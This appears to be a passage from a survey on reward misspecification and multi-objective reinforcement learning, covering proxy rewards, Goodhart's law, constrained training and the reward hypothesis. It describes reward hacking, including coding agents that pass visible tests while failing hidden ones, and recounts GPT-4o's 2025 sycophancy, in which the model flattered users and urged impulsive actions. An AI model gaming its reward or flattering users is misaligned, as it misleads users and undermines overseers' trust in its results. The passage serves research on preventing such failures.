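| Glucose | Measured health risk instead of cost | Stand-in | Yes | No |

In four of the nine cases, the program's behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size, and the true reward dropped sharply. When the proxy was average speed, small networks merged the self-driving cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger networks kept the cars stopped on the slip road.

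To see why this scores well, suppose ten cars have to cover 2 kilometres and one of them is on the slip road. If it merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. If it stays there, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 80 seconds. The average speed across all ten cars rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second. But once the stationary car has waited more than 280 seconds, the average commute is longer than 100 seconds, and it keeps growing.

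In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many patients needed intensive care. This policy kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for health and the economy. Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because people may resent strict rules when they see few signs of illness, and the proxy had no term for this resentment.

Tests on small networks alone would have given little warning of these switches, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each program's actions with those of a trusted program. Every detector did poorly on at least one of five tests. On the COVID test, a detector based on the average difference in actions did no better than guessing, while one based on the range of differences did well. A designer who cannot observe the true reward would not know which detector to rely on.

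The researchers made these proxies faulty on purpose, so five failures in nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail. A "No" in the table does not prove that a proxy is harmless. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

The glucose case also shows that what counts as misspecification depends on whose objective is the intended one. Pan and colleagues considered a patient with little money and defined the true reward as the expected cost of treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Larger networks lowered the health risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator, but with the patient's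 health as the true reward and a faulty proxy that put too much weight on saving insulin.

### Whether capability makes it worse

Later results on language models disagree about whether more capable models exploit flawed proxies more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a hack rate of 0.08 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters after training on a flawed proxy, and 0.45 to 0.50 for base models with 7 to 8 billion. This matches the trend that Pan and colleagues found. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows the opposite trend. It measures the gap between a program's results on tests the agent can see and its results on hidden tests. Nearly all the models do well on the visible tests, but weaker models do much worse on the hidden ones. The gap is smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest still have one.

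The two findings are compatible because a more capable model is better both at finding loopholes and at doing the task as intended. In the experiments with flawed proxies, training rewarded the loopholes directly, so the larger models had more opportunity to learn them. *SpecBench* compares models that differ in much more than size, and a strong coding model can often pass the visible tests by writing a program that really works.

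### Leaving out an objective

A missing objective has, in effect, a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem when all the objectives draw on the same limited resources. In the model, people value every attribute of the world and want more of each, but the proxy depends on only some of them. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

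The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimiser has settled with an omitted attribute still above its minimum. It could then lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase its score, so it cannot have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value to them is the sum of these four quantities, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the quantities' squares at or below 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

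Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. The squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. When revenue and engagement reach their maximum of about 7.1, diversity and well-being are at 0 and the total value is 14.1, less than at the start.

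A stronger theorem says that the true value eventually falls below any level one cares to name. It needs several premises:

- the objectives compete for the same limited resources
- the optimiser pushes the proxy as high as it can go
- pushing any attribute far enough becomes impossible or not worth what it costs in the others
- at least one omitted attribute can fall very low
- nobody changes the proxy along the way

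Objectives often compete, but not always. A van whose reward includes travel time but omits fuel will still save fuel, because shorter trips usually burn less. If the same reward omitted the customers' prizes, the van would do best to stay at the depot. A designer who has to leave out an objective should therefore ask whether the optimiser could gain by sacrificing it.

The premise that the system pushes the proxy as high as possible assumes a perfect optimiser with unlimited time. In the example, a system that stopped halfway would have been an improvement. The premise that trade-offs worsen also matters, because if a unit of revenue were always worth two units of diversity and took the same resources to produce, converting all the diversity into revenue would be right even under a complete reward.

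The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. With a minimum of 0, the recommender loses only 1.9 points from its starting value of 16. If all four attributes had started at 3, for a value of 12, the same neglect of diversity and well-being would have produced a gain of 2.1. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can become extremely bad, as a patient's health can.

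Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, both of which relax a premise. One is to prevent the optimiser from changing any attribute that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But in the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 available units, so the system could not improve anything. This remedy also requires identifying the omitted attributes, which is difficult when the designer could not list them.

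The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. At each update, people reward the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, people would first reward revenue and engagement, until all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. In the worst case, where the optimiser might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the best people can do is switch it off immediately.

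Combining the remedies reaches the best possible state. At each step, people put the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value into the proxy and freeze the rest. In the example, the system would first trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, then well-being for engagement until those reach 5 too. But choosing the right pair at each step requires knowing a great deal about the objectives that were too hard to write down.

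### When a proxy can never do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe whichever optimiser is used. They call a proxy and a true reward **hackable** if one policy can have a higher average proxy return than another but a lower average true return. Otherwise, raising the average proxy return can never lower the average true return.

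Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans or skips each room, this proxy is unhackable, because a higher proxy score always means at least as many clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

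Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

The safe cases disappear once policies can involve chance. Suppose the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom. A policy that cleans the attic half the time, and never cleans another room, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic one time in ten, averages 0.1 on the proxy and 1.1 on the true reward. The second policy is therefore worse under the proxy but better under the true reward.

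Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The result also holds when only policies close to the best proxy return are considered, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

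This condition is so strict that almost every practical reward fails it, including many that work. A single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would ever reach that pair or the difference in true reward is tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy does good or harm. The theorem is a reason to test the trained policy, but it is poor evidence that any particular reward will fail.

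### Why optimisation helps at first and then hurts

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less if rewards are discounted. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

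Suppose a hospital robot has 60 minutes. Delivering a parcel takes 20 minutes and scanning a label takes 10. The hospital wants only deliveries, but the proxy gives one point for each delivery and one for each scan. On a graph of average deliveries against average scans, the direction the proxy rewards is 45 degrees from the direction the hospital wants.

The robot starts out idle, and training moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which increases deliveries and scans equally. The hospital gains along with the proxy until the hour is full, at 2 deliveries and 2 scans. After that, the robot can raise its score only by replacing each delivery with two scans, which take the same amount of time. Training ends with 6 scans and no deliveries.

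Until the policy reaches a limit on what is possible, training on any proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward increases both rewards. After that, training can continue only along the boundary, and this new direction may reduce the true reward. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely this is.

Karwowski and colleagues use the angle to decide when to stop training. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle, and training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example, the arrow has length √2, so setting θ to 45 degrees gives a threshold of 1. The gain per unit is 1.41 until the hour is full and 0.45 afterwards, so training stops at 2 deliveries and 2 scans.

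Stopping early avoids the collapse, but the robot could have made 3 deliveries. If the hospital had valued scans as much as deliveries, stopping would have earned 4 points instead of the achievable 6. The method also fails if the designer underestimates the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A designer who believed the angle was at most 15 degrees would set the threshold at 0.37, and training would continue until the robot delivered nothing.

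Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, including grids and randomly generated tasks. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. They drew the rewards at random, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often this happens with rewards that people write for a particular task. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

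Another line of work looks at how the proxy's errors are distributed. Suppose a planner picks the best-scoring of 1,000 routes. If every score is within a few points of the route's true value, the winner will be a good route. If a sensor fault adds 500 points to one route, that route wins regardless of its true value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that such rare, very large errors determine whether heavy optimisation is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. They call the useless case the weak law and the harmful case the strong law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and also describes a benign case, in which the measure stops being correlated with the goal but the goal keeps improving.

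### Staying close to known behaviour

Pan and colleagues found that a proxy could fail even when it was strongly correlated with the true reward over a policy's runs. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the correlation may hold only for the ordinary behaviour a designer usually has in mind, which they call the base policy. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, so their driving is no evidence that the correlation holds for a policy that does.

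Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. To prevent it, they penalise the new policy for reaching situations and taking actions that are rare under the base policy. If *r* is the correlation and *D* measures how far the two policies differ in this respect, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)*D*)) / *r*

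where both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. (*D* is the chi-squared divergence, which is 0 when the two policies behave identically.) With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 if *D* is 1. If *D* is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen.

They tested this on three of the tasks that Pan and colleagues had used. The table gives the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

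| Policy | Traffic | COVID | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, close to the base policy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The same proxies that did great damage on their own became useful with the penalty. They achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 21% in the COVID task. These results are for the best of several kinds and strengths of penalty, and choosing the best requires some way to measure the true reward.

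The penalty also has to cover the situations a policy reaches. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin at each step differs little from the base policy, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Developers of language models commonly penalise only differences in the choice of action, which brought no improvement over the base policy in the glucose task.

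### When an imperfect reward is good enough

Four of the nine faulty proxies in Pan and colleagues' table did no visible harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting was meant to be a mistake, since the game awards points for destroying enemies. But the larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the true score rose too.

An error is harmless if it leaves the ranking of behaviour unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to the score of every answer.

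Errors that do change the ranking can be harmless too, depending on the optimiser. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual method for training language models with rewards. Policy gradient makes an answer more likely if it scores above the current average. A wrong score therefore does little harm if it stays below that average, unless the answer is one of the best. A wrong score also has little effect over a limited period of training if the model almost never produces the answer.

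Some reward errors help training. In a simple model of training, the push towards an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 1% of the time and half-correctly 30% of the time. If correct answers earn 1 and half-correct answers earn 0.5, the average reward is 0.16. The initial push is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 for half-correct answers and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for correct ones, so training concentrates on half-correct answers. If half-correct answers earn nothing, the reward is less accurate, but training reaches a good policy sooner because only correct answers get a positive push.

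Shang and colleagues prove their results for a simplified model with a single question and exact calculations, and support them with experiments on real language models. They also designed measures of reward quality that account for the harm of each error. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy did, though the predictions were sometimes still weak. A reward that is adequate for one starting model can be poor for another.

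Limits on the optimiser can also make an imperfect reward useful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that most known reward hacking has done little harm and that designers could usually fix the reward. They prove that even a proxy with very little information about what people want can improve on uninformed behaviour, if the optimisation is weak enough. They also prove that when a highly capable optimiser pursues a fixed reward for outcomes, avoiding catastrophe can require an impractical amount of information about what people want. The second proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of others. Human preferences are more regular than this, so the result is a warning about very strong optimisation and has little bearing on a system like a delivery robot.

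### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Combining signals that had each looked useful caused a well-documented failure in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

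OpenAI trains such models on many reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

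The deductions for time and fuel in the van example had a similar effect. Neither alone changed the best plan, but together they made staying at the depot the best plan. Testing each change separately does not reveal such a problem.

The episode involves all three forms of misspecification. A thumbs-up is a poor measure of whether an answer helped, because people sometimes approve of answers that merely agree with them. The new signals also changed the relative weights. The scope was too narrow, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

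Before the release, the standard evaluations looked fine, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the metric shared a fault with the reward it was supposed to check. No test before the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, which it later said was the wrong call.

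The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the measured results look good.

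## Constraints, priority orders and sets of solutions instead of one sum

Weights are hard to choose partly because few people think in exchange rates between objectives. A dispatcher may not know how many minutes of driving a unit of prize is worth, but may know that each van can drive at most 10 minutes a day on average. Instead of setting a weight, the designer can put a limit on one objective, rank the objectives by priority, or look at many solutions before choosing one.

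### A limit in place of a weight

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, defines the constrained decision problem. The task has a main reward and *n* further rewards, each with a threshold θ. The optimiser looks for the policy that makes

*V*₀ as large as possible, subject to *V*₁ ≥ θ₁, …, *V*ₙ ≥ θₙ

where *V*₀ is the average total of the main reward over a run, and *V*₁ to *V*ₙ are those of the others. Costs such as travel time again enter with a minus sign. The orienteering and quota forms of routing are close relatives, but they apply the limit to every tour instead of the average.

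In the three-customer example with hard windows, the van might have to earn as much prize as possible while driving at most 10 minutes a day on average. The usual method puts a temporary price λ on travel, called a **Lagrange multiplier**, and gives a plan with prize *P* and travel time *T* the score

*P* − λ(*T* − 10)

It then repeatedly finds the best plan under the current penalty and adjusts the penalty, raising it if that plan exceeds the limit and lowering it, but never below zero, if the plan stays below. In the table, the penalty changes by 0.1 for each minute above or below the limit.

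| Round | Price λ | Best plan | Travel (minutes) | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | 12 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | C | 12 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | C | 12 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | C | 12 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | A, B | 8 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | C | 12 | +0.2 |

From then on the price swings between 0.6 and 0.8, and the van alternates between the two plans. Over many rounds it averages 10 minutes of travel and a prize of 10.5, the most any policy can earn within the limit.

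The designer sets a limit on driving time, and the method finds the matching weight per minute. This weight settles around 0.75, where the two plans score the same. It is also the extra prize the van could earn each day by serving C more often if the limit rose from 10 minutes to 11. If an extra minute of driving loses the firm only 0.5, the limit is too strict. A limit is also easier to convert to new units than a weight set by hand, because 10 minutes is plainly a sixth of an hour and the method adjusts the weight to match.

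Fixing the weight at 0.75 does not guarantee that the limit is met. The two plans tie at that weight, so an optimiser could return C every day and break the limit. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays at random, Alice does equally well with any strategy, but if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. The multiplier must likewise be able to change in response to the optimiser's choices.

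Limits can also make it necessary to choose actions at random. In a small example from Szepesvári, retold here with a robot, the robot starts in a left or a right room and only its first step counts. It earns a main reward and a limited reward, which must average at least 0. In the right room it earns 1 on both. In the left room it can stay, for 0 on both, or move right, for 1 on the main reward and −1 on the limited one. Suppose it starts on the left three times in four. If it always moves from the left room, the limited reward averages −0.5, which breaks the limit. If it never moves, the main reward averages only 0.25. If it moves at random one time in three, it just meets the limit and the main reward averages 0.5.

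The right proportion depends on how often the robot starts on the left, so a robot that meets the limit at one site can break it, with the same behaviour, at another where it starts on the left more often. With a single reward, by contrast, one policy without randomness is best from every starting point.

Many firms will not want a policy that chooses actions at random, because they have to explain and answer for what it does. Ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. Szepesvári proves that even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, by showing that a fast check could also be used to find a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. The multiplier method can also miss the best plan. If the van may drive at most 6 minutes on any day, the best plan is A alone, but no value of the multiplier selects it, so the firm needs a route solver that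 enforces the limit directly.

### When the limit is impossible or a guess

Suppose the firm instead asks for the least travel that earns an average prize of at least 13. No tour earns more than 12, so every round falls short and the weight on prize keeps rising without limit. Once it passes 4/3, the van serves C every day. Further increases change nothing in this example, but with more customers to choose from, the van would eventually drive for hours to collect a little more prize.

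With a single limit, the designer can check in advance whether any policy meets it by maximising the limited quantity alone. If the best result falls short, no policy does. Several limits may be achievable separately but not together. Linear programming can test them jointly if the problem is small, the policy may randomise and all rewards share one discount factor. If the limits can't all be met, someone has to decide which to relax and by how much, which brings back the question of exchange rates that the limits were meant to avoid.

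Even an achievable limit may be a guess. Designers can take some limits from a contract or the length of a driver's shift, but they have to estimate others, such as the maximum degree to which a chatbot's answers should match a scoring formula.

### Language models trained on several reward models

Developers often train language models on scores from **reward models**, which estimate how people would rate an answer. Raising such a score past some point makes the answers worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied where this happens when training uses two scores, and used those points as limits on the scores.

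They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supply the next line of everyday conversations. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a human reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers averaged several other measures of the quality and variety of the wording to stand in for human judgement, and did not use these measures in training.

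When the researchers trained on either score alone, this evaluation first rose and then fell. They call the score's value at that turning point its **proxy point**. But the two scores are correlated, so training on one also moves the other. They fitted a surface to the evaluation results across both scores, and its peak was not at the two separate proxy points. Limits set at this joint peak worked better than limits set at the separate proxy points.

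Correlation between the scores can move the turning point. Suppose METEOR and the intent score both rise when replies get longer. Training on METEOR alone may reach the best length while the intent score is still moderate. Pushing the intent score to its own separate turning point would then make the replies too long.

The two best methods kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring both scores to reach their targets. One required each score to be at least its target, so the multiplier on a score drops towards zero once the score is high enough, but the score can still drift upwards, as the intent score did. The other required each score to equal its target, so a multiplier could turn negative and pull the score back down. This second method performed slightly better. Both did better than training on a fixed weighted sum, even though the researchers used ten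 preliminary runs to choose the weights, as many as they used to find the targets. Training on the fixed sum was also less stable when they trained for three times as long.

The results depended on how well the limits were set. With limits 10% lower, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation. With limits 10% higher, it pushed both scores past the point where they were useful. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusts the limits during a single run, which saved computation but sometimes settled on a pair that was only locally best. Every version needs some access to the true evaluation. The study covered only one small model, one set of conversations and two scores.

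Later work has applied the method to learned scores and developed its theory. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses it as a baseline with a single reward model that is itself a language model. The theory, however, guaranteed convergence only for the average over training, and only in a simplified setting. In the van example, the average meets the limit, but the latest plan is always 2 minutes above or below it. This matters because a company releases one model, usually the last. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the last model converges when training uses "optimistic" updates, which estimate the next change from the previous one and so reduce the swings. The model will still be badly trained if the limit is badly chosen.

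### Putting one objective first

In a strict priority order, the optimiser compares two plans on the most important objective and uses the next objective only if the plans tie. Researchers call this order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

Two routing papers from 2026, both with Frank Neumann of Adelaide University as a co-author, put punctuality first by different means. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *On the Use of Iterative Problem Solving for the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, require the tour to visit every customer and try to minimise

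travel time + *L* × total lateness

where *L* is the sum of the travel times between all pairs of places, in both directions. For the depot and the three customers, *L* is 64, while the longest tour takes 24 minutes. One minute of lateness therefore outweighs any possible saving in travel.

No tour of all three customers is punctual, but the score still ranks the late ones. The tour A, B, C is 6 minutes late in total and scores 20 + 6 × 64 = 404. The tour B, A, C takes the same 20 minutes but is 8 minutes late and scores 532. Nguyen and colleagues value this ranking because a search may run out of time before it finds a punctual tour, and it must still identify which late tours come closest.

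The formula is still a weighted sum, so it can rank a very slightly late tour above a punctual one. A tour that is a hundredth of a minute late loses only 0.64 points and therefore scores higher than a punctual tour that takes one minute longer. This cannot happen if all times are whole minutes.

*The Traveling Thief Problem with Time Windows* (Angmalisang and Neumann, 2026) scores lateness and profit separately. A thief visits every city and chooses what to steal, slowing down as the bag gets heavier and paying rent on the bag for every unit of time. The solution with less total lateness always ranks higher, and profit matters only when lateness is equal.

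They rejected penalties because the thief can run up so much rent on a long trip that even a punctual solution has an extremely negative profit. If the penalty were 1,000 per minute late, a punctual tour that loses 50,000 would rank below a tour that is one minute late and earns 2,000, even though hard time windows forbid the late tour. A penalty can reproduce a priority order only if the designer knows the range of the lower-priority objective. In the routing problem of Nguyen and colleagues, travel time always lies between zero and *L*, so a large enough penalty is easy to compute.

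How a rule ranks late tours matters because punctual tours can be very hard to find. Angmalisang and Neumann first tried five existing methods on 16 test problems. Two never found a punctual tour, and two others found one on only two problems each. The best method, a route-search program called LKH-3, found one at least once on 12 of the 16 problems, but on only one of the four problems with 225 cities.

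The standard objection to a strict priority order is that it sacrifices any amount of a lower objective for a tiny gain in a higher one. A planner following such an order would accept three more hours of driving to avoid one second of lateness. This does little harm with hard time windows, because all punctual tours tie at zero lateness and the planner then chooses between them by the next objective. If the top objective were travel time measured to the nearest second, ties would be rare and the lower objectives would rarely affect the choice.

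A threshold removes some of this rigidity by treating all values beyond it as equal. A firm could, for example, ignore delays of under two minutes. But Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, point out that the designer may not know the right threshold, and that an objective rarely goes from all-important to worthless at a single point. They also cite experiments in which agents with a safety threshold sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of exceeding it was too high.

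Their alternative turns each objective's value *x* into ln(*x* + 1) if it is positive and 1 − *e*⁻ˣ if it is negative, then adds the results. A gain of 3 on one objective counts as 1.39, which makes up for a loss of 0.5 on another (−0.65) but not a loss of 1 (−1.72). Making up for a loss of 3 would take a gain of about 190 million. The rule therefore protects the worst-off objective almost as firmly as a priority order does, but allows small trades. In tests on simple grid worlds, it learned faster than the threshold method on three of four tasks and performed equally well after training. The designer still has to choose units and a zero point for each objective, since both affect how heavily a loss counts.

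A mild form of priority also appears in the training of AI search agents. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) adds a bonus for finding useful documents to a score for the answer. Both lie between 0 and 1, but the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. When two answers are closer in quality, the bonus can still put the worse one ahead. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 with the full bonus totals 0.85 and beats an answer that scores 0.8 with none. Before training with the bonus, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved runs to see how often each would reverse the order of two answers. This check takes little compute compared with training and needs no evaluation scores.

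### Computing many solutions and letting a person choose

With few objectives, the designer can compute the available trade-offs first and let the people affected choose among them. For the van, this takes four searches. The first has no time limit and finds the tour with the largest total prize, which is C at 12 minutes. With a limit just under 12 minutes, the best tour is A and B, at 8. With a limit just under 8, it is A alone, at 4, and with a limit just under 4, the van stays at the depot. The dispatcher can now see all four plans on the trade-off curve, including the one that no weight selects. This is the ε-constraint method, which Bérubé, Gendreau and Potvin applied to routing with prizes.

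In reinforcement learning, **multi-policy methods** serve the same purpose. The agent receives a separate reward for each objective and learns about all of them, including those that currently have little weight. If fuel becomes expensive, the dispatcher can switch from C to A and B immediately. An agent trained only on one combined reward has to be retrained when the weights change.

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of computing a set of policies, selecting one, running it and reviewing the outcome. The review can separate three faults that a single reward mixes together. If the agent made the wrong trade-off, the overseer selects another policy without retraining. If its estimates were poor, it needs more training. If an objective was missing, the designers have to change the system. Vamplew and colleagues also want agents to hand over decisions when unsure which trade-off people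 would want. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could shut down or call a human, unless the parrot flies straight into the production line.

The number of searches grows quickly with the number of objectives. A designer who tries ten limits on every objective except one needs 10 searches for two objectives, 100 for three and 100,000 for six. Better methods avoid many of these searches, but Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge in a later post that multi-objective learning generally needs more computation than learning from one reward, and that the difference grows with each added objective.

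More objectives also leave the person choosing with a longer list of plans, because a plan drops out only if another beats it on every objective. If the objectives are unrelated, one randomly chosen plan beats another on both of two objectives one time in four. With ten objectives, hardly any plan drops out, because one beats another on all ten only about one time in a thousand.

A list of solutions doesn't determine who should choose from it. The dispatcher, the drivers and the customers may each prefer a different tour. If software makes the choice, someone has to give it a rule, and that rule again contains an exchange rate between the objectives. The list also compares tours only on what was measured, so if nobody measured noise, the dispatcher can't see which tour disturbs the fewest people.

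### Whether one reward is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a single reward could in principle replace all these methods. Two hypotheses in this debate are easy to confuse. Richard Sutton's **reward hypothesis** is that every goal amounts to maximising the average sum of one numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) proposes that an agent maximising even a simple reward in a rich enough world would develop perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help and start a company to collect pebbles.

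Their best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned sophisticated strategies for Go and chess from wins and losses alone. This supports the idea that abilities can develop from a simple reward, but it is little help to a designer with competing objectives, because a highly capable agent can still make trade-offs that nobody wants.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but much of their criticism concerns safety. They compare the pebble collector to the hypothetical machine that turns all available resources into paperclips. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising a single reward, whereas Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is the special case, because a method for any number of rewards also works for one.

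Some of their other arguments are weaker. One is that no single number can represent a priority order. This is true when the objectives vary continuously, but with a finite list of plans, a large enough weight can represent the order, as in the routing score with *L*. Another is that food becomes more valuable to an animal when it is hungry, and water when it is thirsty. A single reward can depend on the animal's condition, so a changing exchange rate does not by itself require several rewards.

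Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals one reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and over lotteries between them. A reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

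- **completeness:** any two options are comparable, even if the result is a tie
- **transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z
- **independence:** mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which is better
- **continuity:** if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y
- **temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step

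Limits on averages violate independence, as in the van example. If the average time is limited to 10 minutes, choosing A and B is better than choosing C, because C takes 12. If the van instead stays at the depot on half the days in each case, the mixture with A and B averages 4 minutes and a prize of 4.5, and the mixture with C averages 6 minutes and a prize of 6. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the preference reverses and the mixture with C is better because its prize is larger.

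Continuity fails too, because it requires an indifference point and there is none here. A alone is worse than A and B together but better than C, which breaks the limit, so some mixture of those two options should be exactly as good as A alone. No proportion achieves this, since a mixture that respects the limit earns at least 9, compared with 4 for A alone, and a mixture that breaks the limit is worse than A alone.

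The theorem leaves open whether real goals satisfy the axioms. Someone who cannot say whether justice matters more than mercy may have no complete ranking to express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must deny that values can be incomparable or incommensurable. For someone who gives up the limit and accepts the axioms, Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward exists and describe an efficient way to construct it from the preferences.

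In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rules that rank policies by their averages on several given rewards. They prove that a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can reproduce the whole ranking only if a weighted sum of the given rewards can. A single Markovian reward therefore cannot reproduce a priority order unless the given rewards all rank policies identically, in exactly opposite ways, or not at all. It also cannot reproduce a rule that maximises one reward subject to a limit on another, unless the two rewards rank policies identically or the limit makes no difference because every policy meets it or none can exceed it.

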